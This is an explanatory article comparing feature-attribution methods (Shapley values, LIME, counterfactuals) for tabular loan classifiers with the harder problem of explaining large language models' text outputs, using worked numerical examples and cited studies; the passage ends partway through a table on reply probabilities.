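# Why explaining a large language model differs from explaining a classifier with structured inputs

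## How the decisions of a structured-input classifier are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a given output. Its best-known methods were developed for models that take a fixed list of facts and return a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient has diabetes. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes and returns free text. People often use the same methods to explain both. Whether those methods still work for a language model depends on the assumptions behind them, which are easiest to see in the example of a loan application.

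A lender keeps each loan application as one row of a table. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) uses a public table of this kind, with 32,581 consumer loans and eleven columns. Seven columns contain numbers: age, annual income, years in the current job, amount requested, interest rate, the loan as a share of income, and length of credit history. The other four contain categories: housing status, purpose of the loan, an internal grade from A to G, and whether a credit bureau has an earlier default on file. Each column is a feature, which is a named input with a fixed meaning and place. A structured-input classifier takes such a row and returns a score or probability for each of a few classes, here "repaid" and "defaulted". The lender sets a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

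A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant. A global explanation describes the model across all applicants. Analysts often build a global explanation by averaging local ones, which loses information about individual decisions. Pratama and Tseng averaged the size of each feature's local scores and ignored the sign. In their data, income lowered the estimated risk for 53% of applicants and raised it for almost as many. They consider this a weakness of the scores, but it is also roughly what one would expect when some applicants earn a lot and others little. A global explanation can therefore be correct that income matters without showing whether it counted against a particular refused applicant.

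### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

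Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model a list of the factors that had raised or lowered a loan applicant's estimated risk, and asked it to describe them in two or three plain sentences. In the case they audited, the text read well but presented three of the four factors as raising the risk when the list showed them lowering it.

People can't reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented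 how the model worked. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important inputs and checking whether the output changes. Different tests can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

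### Shapley values

A lender uses a model to score applicants and approves those who score at least 0.65. An applicant with an income of 52,000 dollars a year and heavy debts gets an approval score of 0.60, so the lender refuses the application. In this simplified example, only income and debt affect the score. An attribution score measures how much one part of the input contributed to the output, and the most widely used method for calculating it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the approval score.

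The recipe needs the model's score for every combination of features:

| Features supplied | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.35 |
| Income and debt | 0.60 |

The 0.50 in the top row is the model's average score across applicants. The effect of each feature depends on the order in which the two are added. If income is added first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20, and debt then lowers it by 0.10 to 0.60. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 0.15 to 0.35, and income then raises it by 0.25 to 0.60. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over both. Income gets (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = +0.225 and debt gets (−0.15 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.125. These sum to +0.10, the difference between the average score of 0.50 and this applicant's 0.60.

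For a set $N$ of $M$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the features in the set $S$. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features of $S$ come before it. With two features, both fractions equal one half.

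Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into everyday machine learning under the name SHAP. They showed that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers must sum to the model's output. A feature that is absent must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number must not fall. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, because it makes SHAP look like the correct method rather than another rule of thumb.

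The theorem fixes how to divide the model's output among the features, but it doesn't define that output when some features are missing. Most classifiers cannot run on a row with a blank in it, so someone has to decide what "income only" means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the features that are present. In practice, analysts usually assume that the features are independent and fill the gap with values from other people's rows. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that a missing debt can be filled in from all applicants or only from those with a similar income. Unless the features are independent, the two methods give different Shapley values for the same applicant and model. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

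The other practical difficulty is that the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. A loan table with eleven columns has 2,048 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, treated 100 words as features, which was far too many for exact calculation.

### A simple model fitted nearby: LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, starts from the thought that a complicated model may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows. They make many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it at random. They run the original model on each copy and record its output. They weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more. Then they fit a simple model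 to these weighted results, typically a weighted sum of a few features, and present its coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ lists which parts the copy kept, $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short.

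The four scores in the table are enough to try LIME's procedure. If the applicant's full row has a weight of 1, the two rows with one feature missing have a weight of one half each, and the empty row has a weight of a quarter, the best-fitting sum assigns +0.233 to income and −0.117 to debt. These are close to the Shapley values, but they add up to 0.117, while the score changed by 0.10. The fitted model offsets this with its constant term, which is 0.478 instead of the true starting score of 0.50. The coefficients depend on the weights, and Lundberg and Lee found the one set of weights with which LIME's procedure returns the Shapley values exactly. Kernel SHAP, a common way of computing SHAP, does this calculation.

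Explanations of this sort can reveal faults that an accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

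### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may care less about what went into the score than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed it. The lender might write to the applicant above, "We refused your loan. If your income had been 3,000 dollars higher, we would have approved it." This means only that the model scores the same row at 0.65 when the income column contains 55,000.

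To find such a statement, a program searches for a new row $x'$ that reaches the wanted score $y'$ and stays as near as possible to the real row $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. The second term, $d$, measures how far the row has moved. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features.

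The choice of distance $d$ matters a lot. In a test on law-school records, Wachter and colleagues asked what each student would have needed for an average predicted grade. With an unscaled distance, the program proposed a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the scaled distance, it kept the grade average unchanged and changed the entrance-test score instead. For the two black students, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. However, a counterfactual that keeps race unchanged is not evidence that the decision did not depend on race, because a counterfactual shows only some of the factors behind a decision.

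Income has the highest Shapley value in the explanation, +0.225, because the applicant's income is good compared with the average applicant's. The counterfactual is still a higher income, because it compares the applicant with the lender's threshold, and the income was too low to meet it. There will usually be several counterfactuals, since paying off part of the debt might have worked equally well, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people more than one.

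### What the methods rely on

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe the setting of all these methods as a fixed mapping from one input to one output. Spelled out for the loan, it contains six conditions:

- The input consists of named features, each with the same meaning for every applicant, so that a number attached to "income" makes sense on its own.
- An analyst can remove or change a feature and still have an input on which the model's output means something.
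- The output is a single number. Shapley values are averages of differences between outputs, LIME fits a curve to outputs, and the counterfactual search measures the distance to a target output. Where a model has several classes, the analyst picks one class and explains its score.
- The mapping is repeatable: the same row gives the same score every time, so any change in the score comes from the change in the row.
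- The decision takes one step, from row to score.
- One component takes that step, and the analyst probes that component.

A system made of several models can also meet the last condition, as long as the whole system takes in a row and returns a number. Pratama and Tseng's credit model consisted of five models and a small network that combined their scores. They wrapped all six in a single function and explained that function, because no single part made the decision.

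### Weaknesses in the easy case

Even when all six conditions hold, these explanations are less reliable than their popularity suggests, and much of the problem comes from correlated features. Filling in a missing value from another applicant's row can produce a person who does not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's score for such a person may be arbitrary. Counterfactual searches have the same problem. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) gives the example of a suggested change that leads to a ten-year-old with a PhD. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent, and defended this by arguing that a lender could hardly build an accurate causal model of its applicants and also explain it to them.

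Correlation also makes the ranking of features unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it orders every feature. The proof was checked by computer, using the proof language Lean. If salary and bonus carry nearly the same information, some equally good models will rely more on salary and others on bonus. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put salary first for some and bonus first for others, so it cannot be stable.

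One simulation tested how chance differences between models could affect the reasons a lender gives applicants. It used 10,000 applications, with five correlated kinds of income and three unrelated features, and 25 models that differed only by chance. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Averaging the attributions over all 25 models made the main reason stable, but required treating some features as tied. The average also may not faithfully explain a refusal, because it describes all 25 models and the lender used only one.

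The 43.2% comes from conditions chosen to bring out the effect of correlation, so it doesn't measure how often instability occurs in real lending. In a table of 32,581 actual loans, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features but no instability. Instability requires correlated features to be about equally important, and these were not. Age, for instance, contributed three times as much as length of credit history.

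Even when a model is stable, different methods can explain it differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where two explanations disagreed on whether bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it. Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods directly and found more disagreement on a German credit dataset with twenty features than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven. They then asked practitioners how they dealt with disagreements. In 86% of the responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know.

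Pratama and Tseng's results make the same point, apparently on the same table that Caraker and colleagues found so stable, since the number of loans and the column names match. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but two random lists of ten would share about six, because the model had only 17 input columns after the categories had been split up. The two methods agreed only weakly on the order of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could easily be chance.

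Some of the disagreement is random noise. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to the randomness of its altered copies, but later studies found it less stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for the same applicant varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods as highly unstable on a bank dataset and a home-equity credit dataset, and left them out of its main analysis for that reason. How the lender codes a feature also matters. When a lender replaces exact age with age bands, the model's score for an applicant shifts a little. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, SHAP's number for age tended to shift along with the score, while LIME's barely did. LIME may look robust here only because its own noise hides the effect.

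The most far-reaching objection concerns what a reader may conclude from an attribution score, even a perfectly computed one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. (Caraker and colleagues use the same word for something else.) "Linear" means that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. Suppose someone wants to use the scores to tell whether a bit more income would raise or lower this applicant's approval score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test and prove that

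$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

for any test that looks only at the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of being right when the answer is "lower" and when it is "raise". Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so the attribution adds nothing.

In a model with a single feature, completeness forces the score for income to equal the model's output minus its average output, say 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. That number is the same whether the model's output is still rising with income at 52,000 dollars or has just passed its peak and is falling. With more features, the scores constrain the model's local behavior even less, because a flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still reach the required total through its behavior elsewhere. The score of +0.225 for income is therefore correct, but the applicant cannot conclude from it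 that earning more would help.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where attribution does reveal the direction, and it concerns only the worst case among all the models that a flexible class can express. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises in trained models, using small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that examine only how the model behaves near the input being explained, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

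Their remedy is to test the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again many times. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which the feature mattered, with no false alarms. For a loan model, that many runs takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 runs in under three seconds on a laptop. A counterfactual explanation is also a direct test of the model, so the theorem does not apply to it. Anyone with access to the model can enter 55,000 and see whether the score reaches 0.65.

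Karolczak and Stefanowski nevertheless find that work on tabular data still relies heavily on SHAP and LIME. They also cite experiments in which people who saw a model's feature weights were worse at spotting its errors than people who did not.

### The same application as a letter

Suppose the applicant writes to the lender instead of filling in a form. The letter mentions six years at the same garage, an income of about $52,000 a year before tax, two credit cards whose balances got out of control during a divorce, and a brother who could help if needed. The lender passes the letter to a language model, which writes the reply.

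The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Everything the model receives before it answers is the prompt. That includes the applicant's letter and also text the applicant never sees, such as the lender's instruction to assess the application, decide, and answer politely with a reason. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, as the next piece of text. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This goes on until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

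$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model's parameters are the numbers that turn the text into probabilities. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The small network in Wachter and colleagues' law-school test had 941 parameters. The language model that wrote Pratama and Tseng's credit explanations has 2.7 billion, which is small by current standards.

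There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding, which Pratama and Tseng used, always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually adjusted to favour the likelier tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. If the reply so far is "We are", and the model gives "pleased" a probability of 0.55 and "sorry" 0.40, greedy decoding continues with "pleased". Unadjusted sampling continues with "sorry" 40% of the time, and the model then computes each later token, including the ones that state the reason, from a text that already opens like a refusal.

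## Text input has no fixed features to give credit to

On the loan form, the applicant's income is a number in the income column. In the letter, it is part of a sentence, and "52,000" only means something together with "a year" and "before tax". Another applicant might mention income in the first line, describe it in words or leave it out. An attribution method needs a list of parts to score, so anyone explaining a language model's answer to a letter must first choose those parts.

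### Choosing the parts

Sarpong and Commey include pieces of words, whole tokens, longer spans, sentences and entire documents among the possible units. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) doubt that "feature" is still the right word for such parts. Their software scores whole sentences first, then splits a few of them into phrases or words.

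The choice of unit affects the explanation. Suppose the letter contains the sentence "I have never missed a payment". Scored as a single unit, it probably counts in the applicant's favour. If each word is scored separately, "missed" may look irrelevant or even harmful. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes scoring a sentence either by averaging the scores of its tokens or by removing the whole sentence and seeing what changes. The two methods can give different results. If the applicant pads the sentence with neutral words, the average falls, but removing the sentence has much the same effect as before. If the letter mentions the clean record twice, removing either sentence may change almost nothing, while removing both changes a lot.

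No unit of text is best for every attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared words with sentences as units for tracing which earlier parts of a conversation had influenced a model's output. Sentences worked better for two of the three methods. Words were consistently better for the third, and on one of the two sets of conversations they raised the share of true sources found by up to 0.28. However, using words made that method too slow for long conversations.

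The analyst also has to decide whether the model's own words count as input. When a language model writes the twentieth word of a refusal, it reads the first nineteen along with the letter. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied a standard attribution method to a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The model wrote those words in response to the question, so these figures don't show that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this misreading the self-attribution fallacy. To find out which words of the prompt mattered, the analyst can hold the model's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the prompt's words alone.

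### Removing a word

Shapley values and LIME both measure a part's effect by removing it. On the form, an analyst can fill the gap with another applicant's income. A letter has no column of alternative values for its third word, so the analyst has to decide what "without this word" means. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" leaves "I have missed a payment", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in the model's output then shows the effect of admitting to a missed payment, but the analyst probably wanted to know how much mentioning a clean record helped the applicant. Deleting "missed" leaves "I have never a payment", which hardly anyone would write, so the model's response may have little to do with lending.

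There are several alternatives to deletion, and each asks the model a different question:

| What takes the place of "never" | Resulting sentence | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | I have missed a payment | The effect of stating the opposite |
| A blank symbol (a mask) | I have ___ missed a payment | The model's reaction to a gap |
| A word close in meaning | I have rarely missed a payment | The difference between "never" and "rarely" |
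| Words suggested by another model | I have just missed a payment, I have never missed a payment, and so on | The difference from an average over the suggestions |

Inputs unlike anything in a model's training data are called out-of-distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the main problem with using them in explanations is that the model never learned from data how to respond to them. Its response therefore depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which its training started. A more common complaint is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because the removed word mattered or because the altered text was strange. They disagree, because for a given trained model, removing the word unambiguously did change the output. They give the example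 of a classifier that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its output for a word, an analyst replaces the word with a mask and compares the two outputs. The mask never appeared in the training examples, so every explanation rests on an output that the data did not determine, although readers expect the explanation to show what the model has learned.

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that they had trained to classify sentences. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with the mask and stopping the model from attending to them. When RoBERTa classified film reviews, cutting tokens out of the text gave accuracy up to 4.72 percentage points lower than blocking attention did. Replacing tokens with words suggested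 by another model produced the most natural sentences, but accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text is unfamiliar to the model. This inference is doubtful for the suggested words, because a fluent guess can introduce false information, and a model that uses it is working as it should.

Their solution is to also train the model on texts with most of the words removed. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.7 points on average. It also nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. But a lender that rents a commercial language model cannot retrain it this way. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, while most chat models were trained to predict the next token, without masks, so the good results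 for the mask may not carry over to them.

The same problem affects tests that measure faithfulness by deleting words. Hase and colleagues found that explanations often scored much better on ordinary models than on models trained on texts with words removed. They attribute this to how strange the altered texts are, which makes it easy to find deletions that push an ordinary model's confidence very high or very low.

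### Meaning that comes from combinations

Suppose that the problem of removal were solved and that the model returned a single approval score. (Getting such a number out of a written reply is a separate difficulty.) Take "never" and "missed" as the two parts to be scored, with these invented results:

| Words present | Sentence | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | I have a payment | 0.50 |
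| "never" only | I have never a payment | 0.50 |
| "missed" only | I have missed a payment | 0.30 |
| Both | I have never missed a payment | 0.70 |

"Never" leaves the score unchanged if it is added first and raises it by 0.40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is +0.20. "Missed" lowers the score by 0.20 if it is added first and raises it by 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. The two values add up to the full change from 0.50 to 0.70, as they should. But a reader would conclude that "missed" made no difference, although adding it changes the score by 0.20 in either order.

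To measure how much such a summary loses, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, check how well an explanation predicts the model's output for different subsets $S$ of the words:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat f(S)-f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(f(S)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f(S)$ is the model's output, $\hat f(S)$ is the prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The Shapley values in the example predict 0.70 for "never" alone and 0.50 for "missed" alone. Both predictions are wrong by 0.20, so $R^2$ is 0. The best possible sum of two separate word scores reaches an $R^2$ of 0.5. To reproduce all four results, the explanation needs a term for the combination. It can then start at 0.50, subtract 0.20 if "missed" is present, and add 0.40 if both words are present. That last term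 belongs to neither word alone, and any rule for dividing it between them loses information.

Real text contains many such cases. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) discusses a film review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". The word "not" has almost no sentiment of its own, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

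A word's effect can also depend on its position. Malmqvist took the five most influential adjectives for each of five models and moved them to different places in the prompt. The adjectives originally appeared in an instruction before a multiple-choice question. In another version, Malmqvist asked the model to play an expert with the quality the adjective named. This reversed the direction of the adjective's effect in at least nine of 25 cases. For the small model phi-3, "long" had a Shapley value of −0.037 in the original position, −0.138 at the end of the prompt and +0.008 in the description of the expert.

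### Wording and format

The order of a table's columns and its typeface don't affect the classifier, but a language model processes everything in the prompt, including punctuation and layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which different separators, capitalization and spacing changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala et al., 2025) tested ten language models on data about loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States, presented in several text formats. One was a bare list of fields, and another was a sentence such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The format affected both how well the models predicted the right decision and how differently they treated men and women. The facts about each applicant were the same in every format, so scores for age, income and other fields could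 not explain these differences.

Rewording affects accuracy, though less than the figure of 76 points suggests. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions rewritten with either synonyms or a different sentence structure. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changes in structure lowered it by 1.64. However, some of the synonyms were not equivalent. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which could confuse a student too.

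Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers mark the answers. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 differently worded templates. When they marked one model's answers to a science test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

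Averages can stay stable while individual answers change, and an explanation usually concerns an individual answer. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the rest, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template's wording. The share of consistent questions was lowest on a test of graduate-level science, at 52%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these differences.

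This is a problem for any method that alters the prompt. Removing a word removes its content but also changes the wording and rhythm of the text, and the change in output reflects both. One precaution is to repeat the analysis on several paraphrases of the letter and trust only the results that persist, but this multiplies the number of model calls.

### The number of subsets

Calculating exact Shapley values requires trying every subset of the features. Ten features have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ subsets, while a letter of 300 tokens has $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Splitting the letter into fifteen sentences reduces the number to 32,768, but scores for sentences do not show which words within them mattered. Every practical method therefore tries a small selection of the subsets and makes assumptions about the rest.

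The simplest approach is to choose subsets at random. Malmqvist tried 200 subsets of the 100 adjectives for each question, which took 57,000 calls per model for 285 questions. With the follow-up experiments, the whole study needed about 1.4 million calls. Random sampling makes the estimates less precise. The largest effects were clearly distinguishable from chance, but Malmqvist acknowledges that the estimates for adjectives in the middle of the ranking are noisier. Malmqvist also ran a second test on two of the models, and each model's adjective rankings from the two tests were practically uncorrelated. Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but noisy estimates could have produced the same result.

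Local Shapley, which Chen and colleagues introduced as L-Shapley, assumes that words interact mainly with their neighbours. It scores each word using only subsets of the words within $k$ places on either side. For a text of $d$ words this takes about $2^{2k}d$ model calls, so a 300-word letter with $k=2$ needs about 4,800. Chen and colleagues also proved that if a word is nearly independent of the distant words once its neighbours are known, with any remaining dependence at most $\varepsilon$, its score differs from the true Shapley value by at most $4\varepsilon$ on average. In their experiments on text and image classifiers, the method compared favourably with random sampling.

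The assumption is reasonable for "not heartwarming", but words in a letter often depend on words further away. If the applicant writes "I have never missed a payment" in the first paragraph and "That was true until my divorce" in the third, a window of two words on either side cannot capture how the second sentence changes the first. Even within the first sentence, "payment" is three places from "never", outside the window.

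Kang and colleagues assume instead that only a few combinations of words matter, wherever those words appear in the text. Their method, SPEX, chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Here, the message is the set of important combinations. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions managed about 20. On long texts, its explanations predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than separate word scores did. But it still needs many model calls, roughly 20,000 for a text with 100 parts.

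Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers fitted a set of trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts and used the trees to identify the important combinations. Their explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than separate word scores, which stopped improving even with more calls. By their formula, a 300-word letter would need between 5,000 and 20,000 calls.

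Both methods can miss effects that do not fit their assumptions, such as a combination whose parts do nothing on their own. The explanations are also harder to read than a list of word scores, since ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to reach its full accuracy in two of the tests. The removal problem also remains, because Butler and colleagues fit and test their explanations on texts with, on average, half the parts masked. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that an explanation predicts how the model responds to texts with many parts missing, which may differ from how it responds to a complete letter.

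Another option is to experiment on a smaller model instead of the original. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the commercial model once to get its answer. It then masks different parts of the prompt and uses a smaller open model to compute how probable that same answer would be each time. Fitting a LIME-style weighted sum to these results gives the scores. For longer texts, it adds Sparse-K, a sampling scheme meant to make the number of altered prompts grow only slowly with the number of parts.

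Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that asks the commercial model for a new answer to every altered prompt. In each of 50 test questions, they had marked the five words they considered most influential. RoPE-LIME reached an F1 score of 0.508 and gSMILE 0.368, where 1 means that a method picked exactly the marked words. On a second measure, where random guessing scores 0.5, RoPE-LIME scored 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431, so even the better method was only slightly better than chance. In a separate test with sentences as units, on texts of nine to eleven sentences, Sparse-K reached an F1 of 0.455, compared with 0.272 for the simple method of removing one sentence at a time. Part of that lead may come from Picov and Goru trying several settings on the same texts and reporting the best.

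RoPE-LIME makes these savings by explaining a smaller model instead of the commercial one. The smaller model may assign the answer a high probability for reasons that played no part in the commercial model's computation. Comparing the scores with words that people marked cannot reveal this, because it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. RoPE-LIME also discards the sign of each score, so it could show that "missed" was influential but not whether the word helped or hurt the applicant.

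*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) extends the idea with a separate network that scores how well each sentence of the prompt fits a chosen part of the reply, so producing an explanation requires no calls to the original model. But a sentence in the letter can fit the reply well even if the model did not use it.

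## Text output gives no single number to explain

For the applicant on the loan form, the approval score is 0.70 with income alone and 0.60 once the debt is added, so an analyst can subtract the first score from the second and call the debt's effect −0.10. A language model takes the applicant's letter and returns another letter. If the analyst removes a sentence and the model writes a slightly different refusal, there is no obvious way to subtract one refusal from the other. Shapley values, LIME and the counterfactual search all need a numeric output.

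Some formal definitions avoid the problem by explaining only one token. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, define a local explanation as a simple function that imitates the model near one prompt, much as LIME does, and take the model's output to be the single most probable next token. For the loan letter, that token might be "Dear", and explaining it would not help an applicant who wants to know about the refusal. To explain a whole reply, the analyst needs a rule that turns text into a number, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer.

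### The probability of the original reply

If the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can hold the original reply fixed and check how probable it remains when part of the prompt is missing. The model doesn't write anything new. The analyst feeds it the original reply token by token, records the probability of each token, and averages the logarithms:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y^o_t\mid x,\,y^o_{<t})$$

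Here $x$ is the altered prompt, $y^o$ is the original reply and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. A sentence's score is the drop in $S$ when the analyst removes that sentence from the prompt.

Suppose the whole reply is "Loan refused" and each word is one token. With the full letter, the model gives "Loan" a probability of 0.8 and then "refused" a probability of 0.5. The average of the two logarithms is −0.458. Without the sentence "I am asking for a loan of $8,000", the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, and the average is −0.805. The sentence's score is the difference between the two averages, 0.347.

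*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds the logarithms instead of averaging them. The sentence then scores 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because removing it halves the probability of the reply from 0.40 to 0.20. For any one reply, the sum and the average rank the parts of the prompt in the same order. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer the average because it makes replies of different lengths comparable. However, averaging also makes decisive effects look small. If removing the sentence halved the probability of only one token in a 100-token reply, the average would be 0.007.

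A bigger problem is that the number depends on the exact wording. The model could have refused the loan in several ways, and their probabilities might look like this:

| Reply | Full letter | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refused | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Loan declined | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Application refused | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Application declined | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Either kind of approval | 0.10 | 0.10 |

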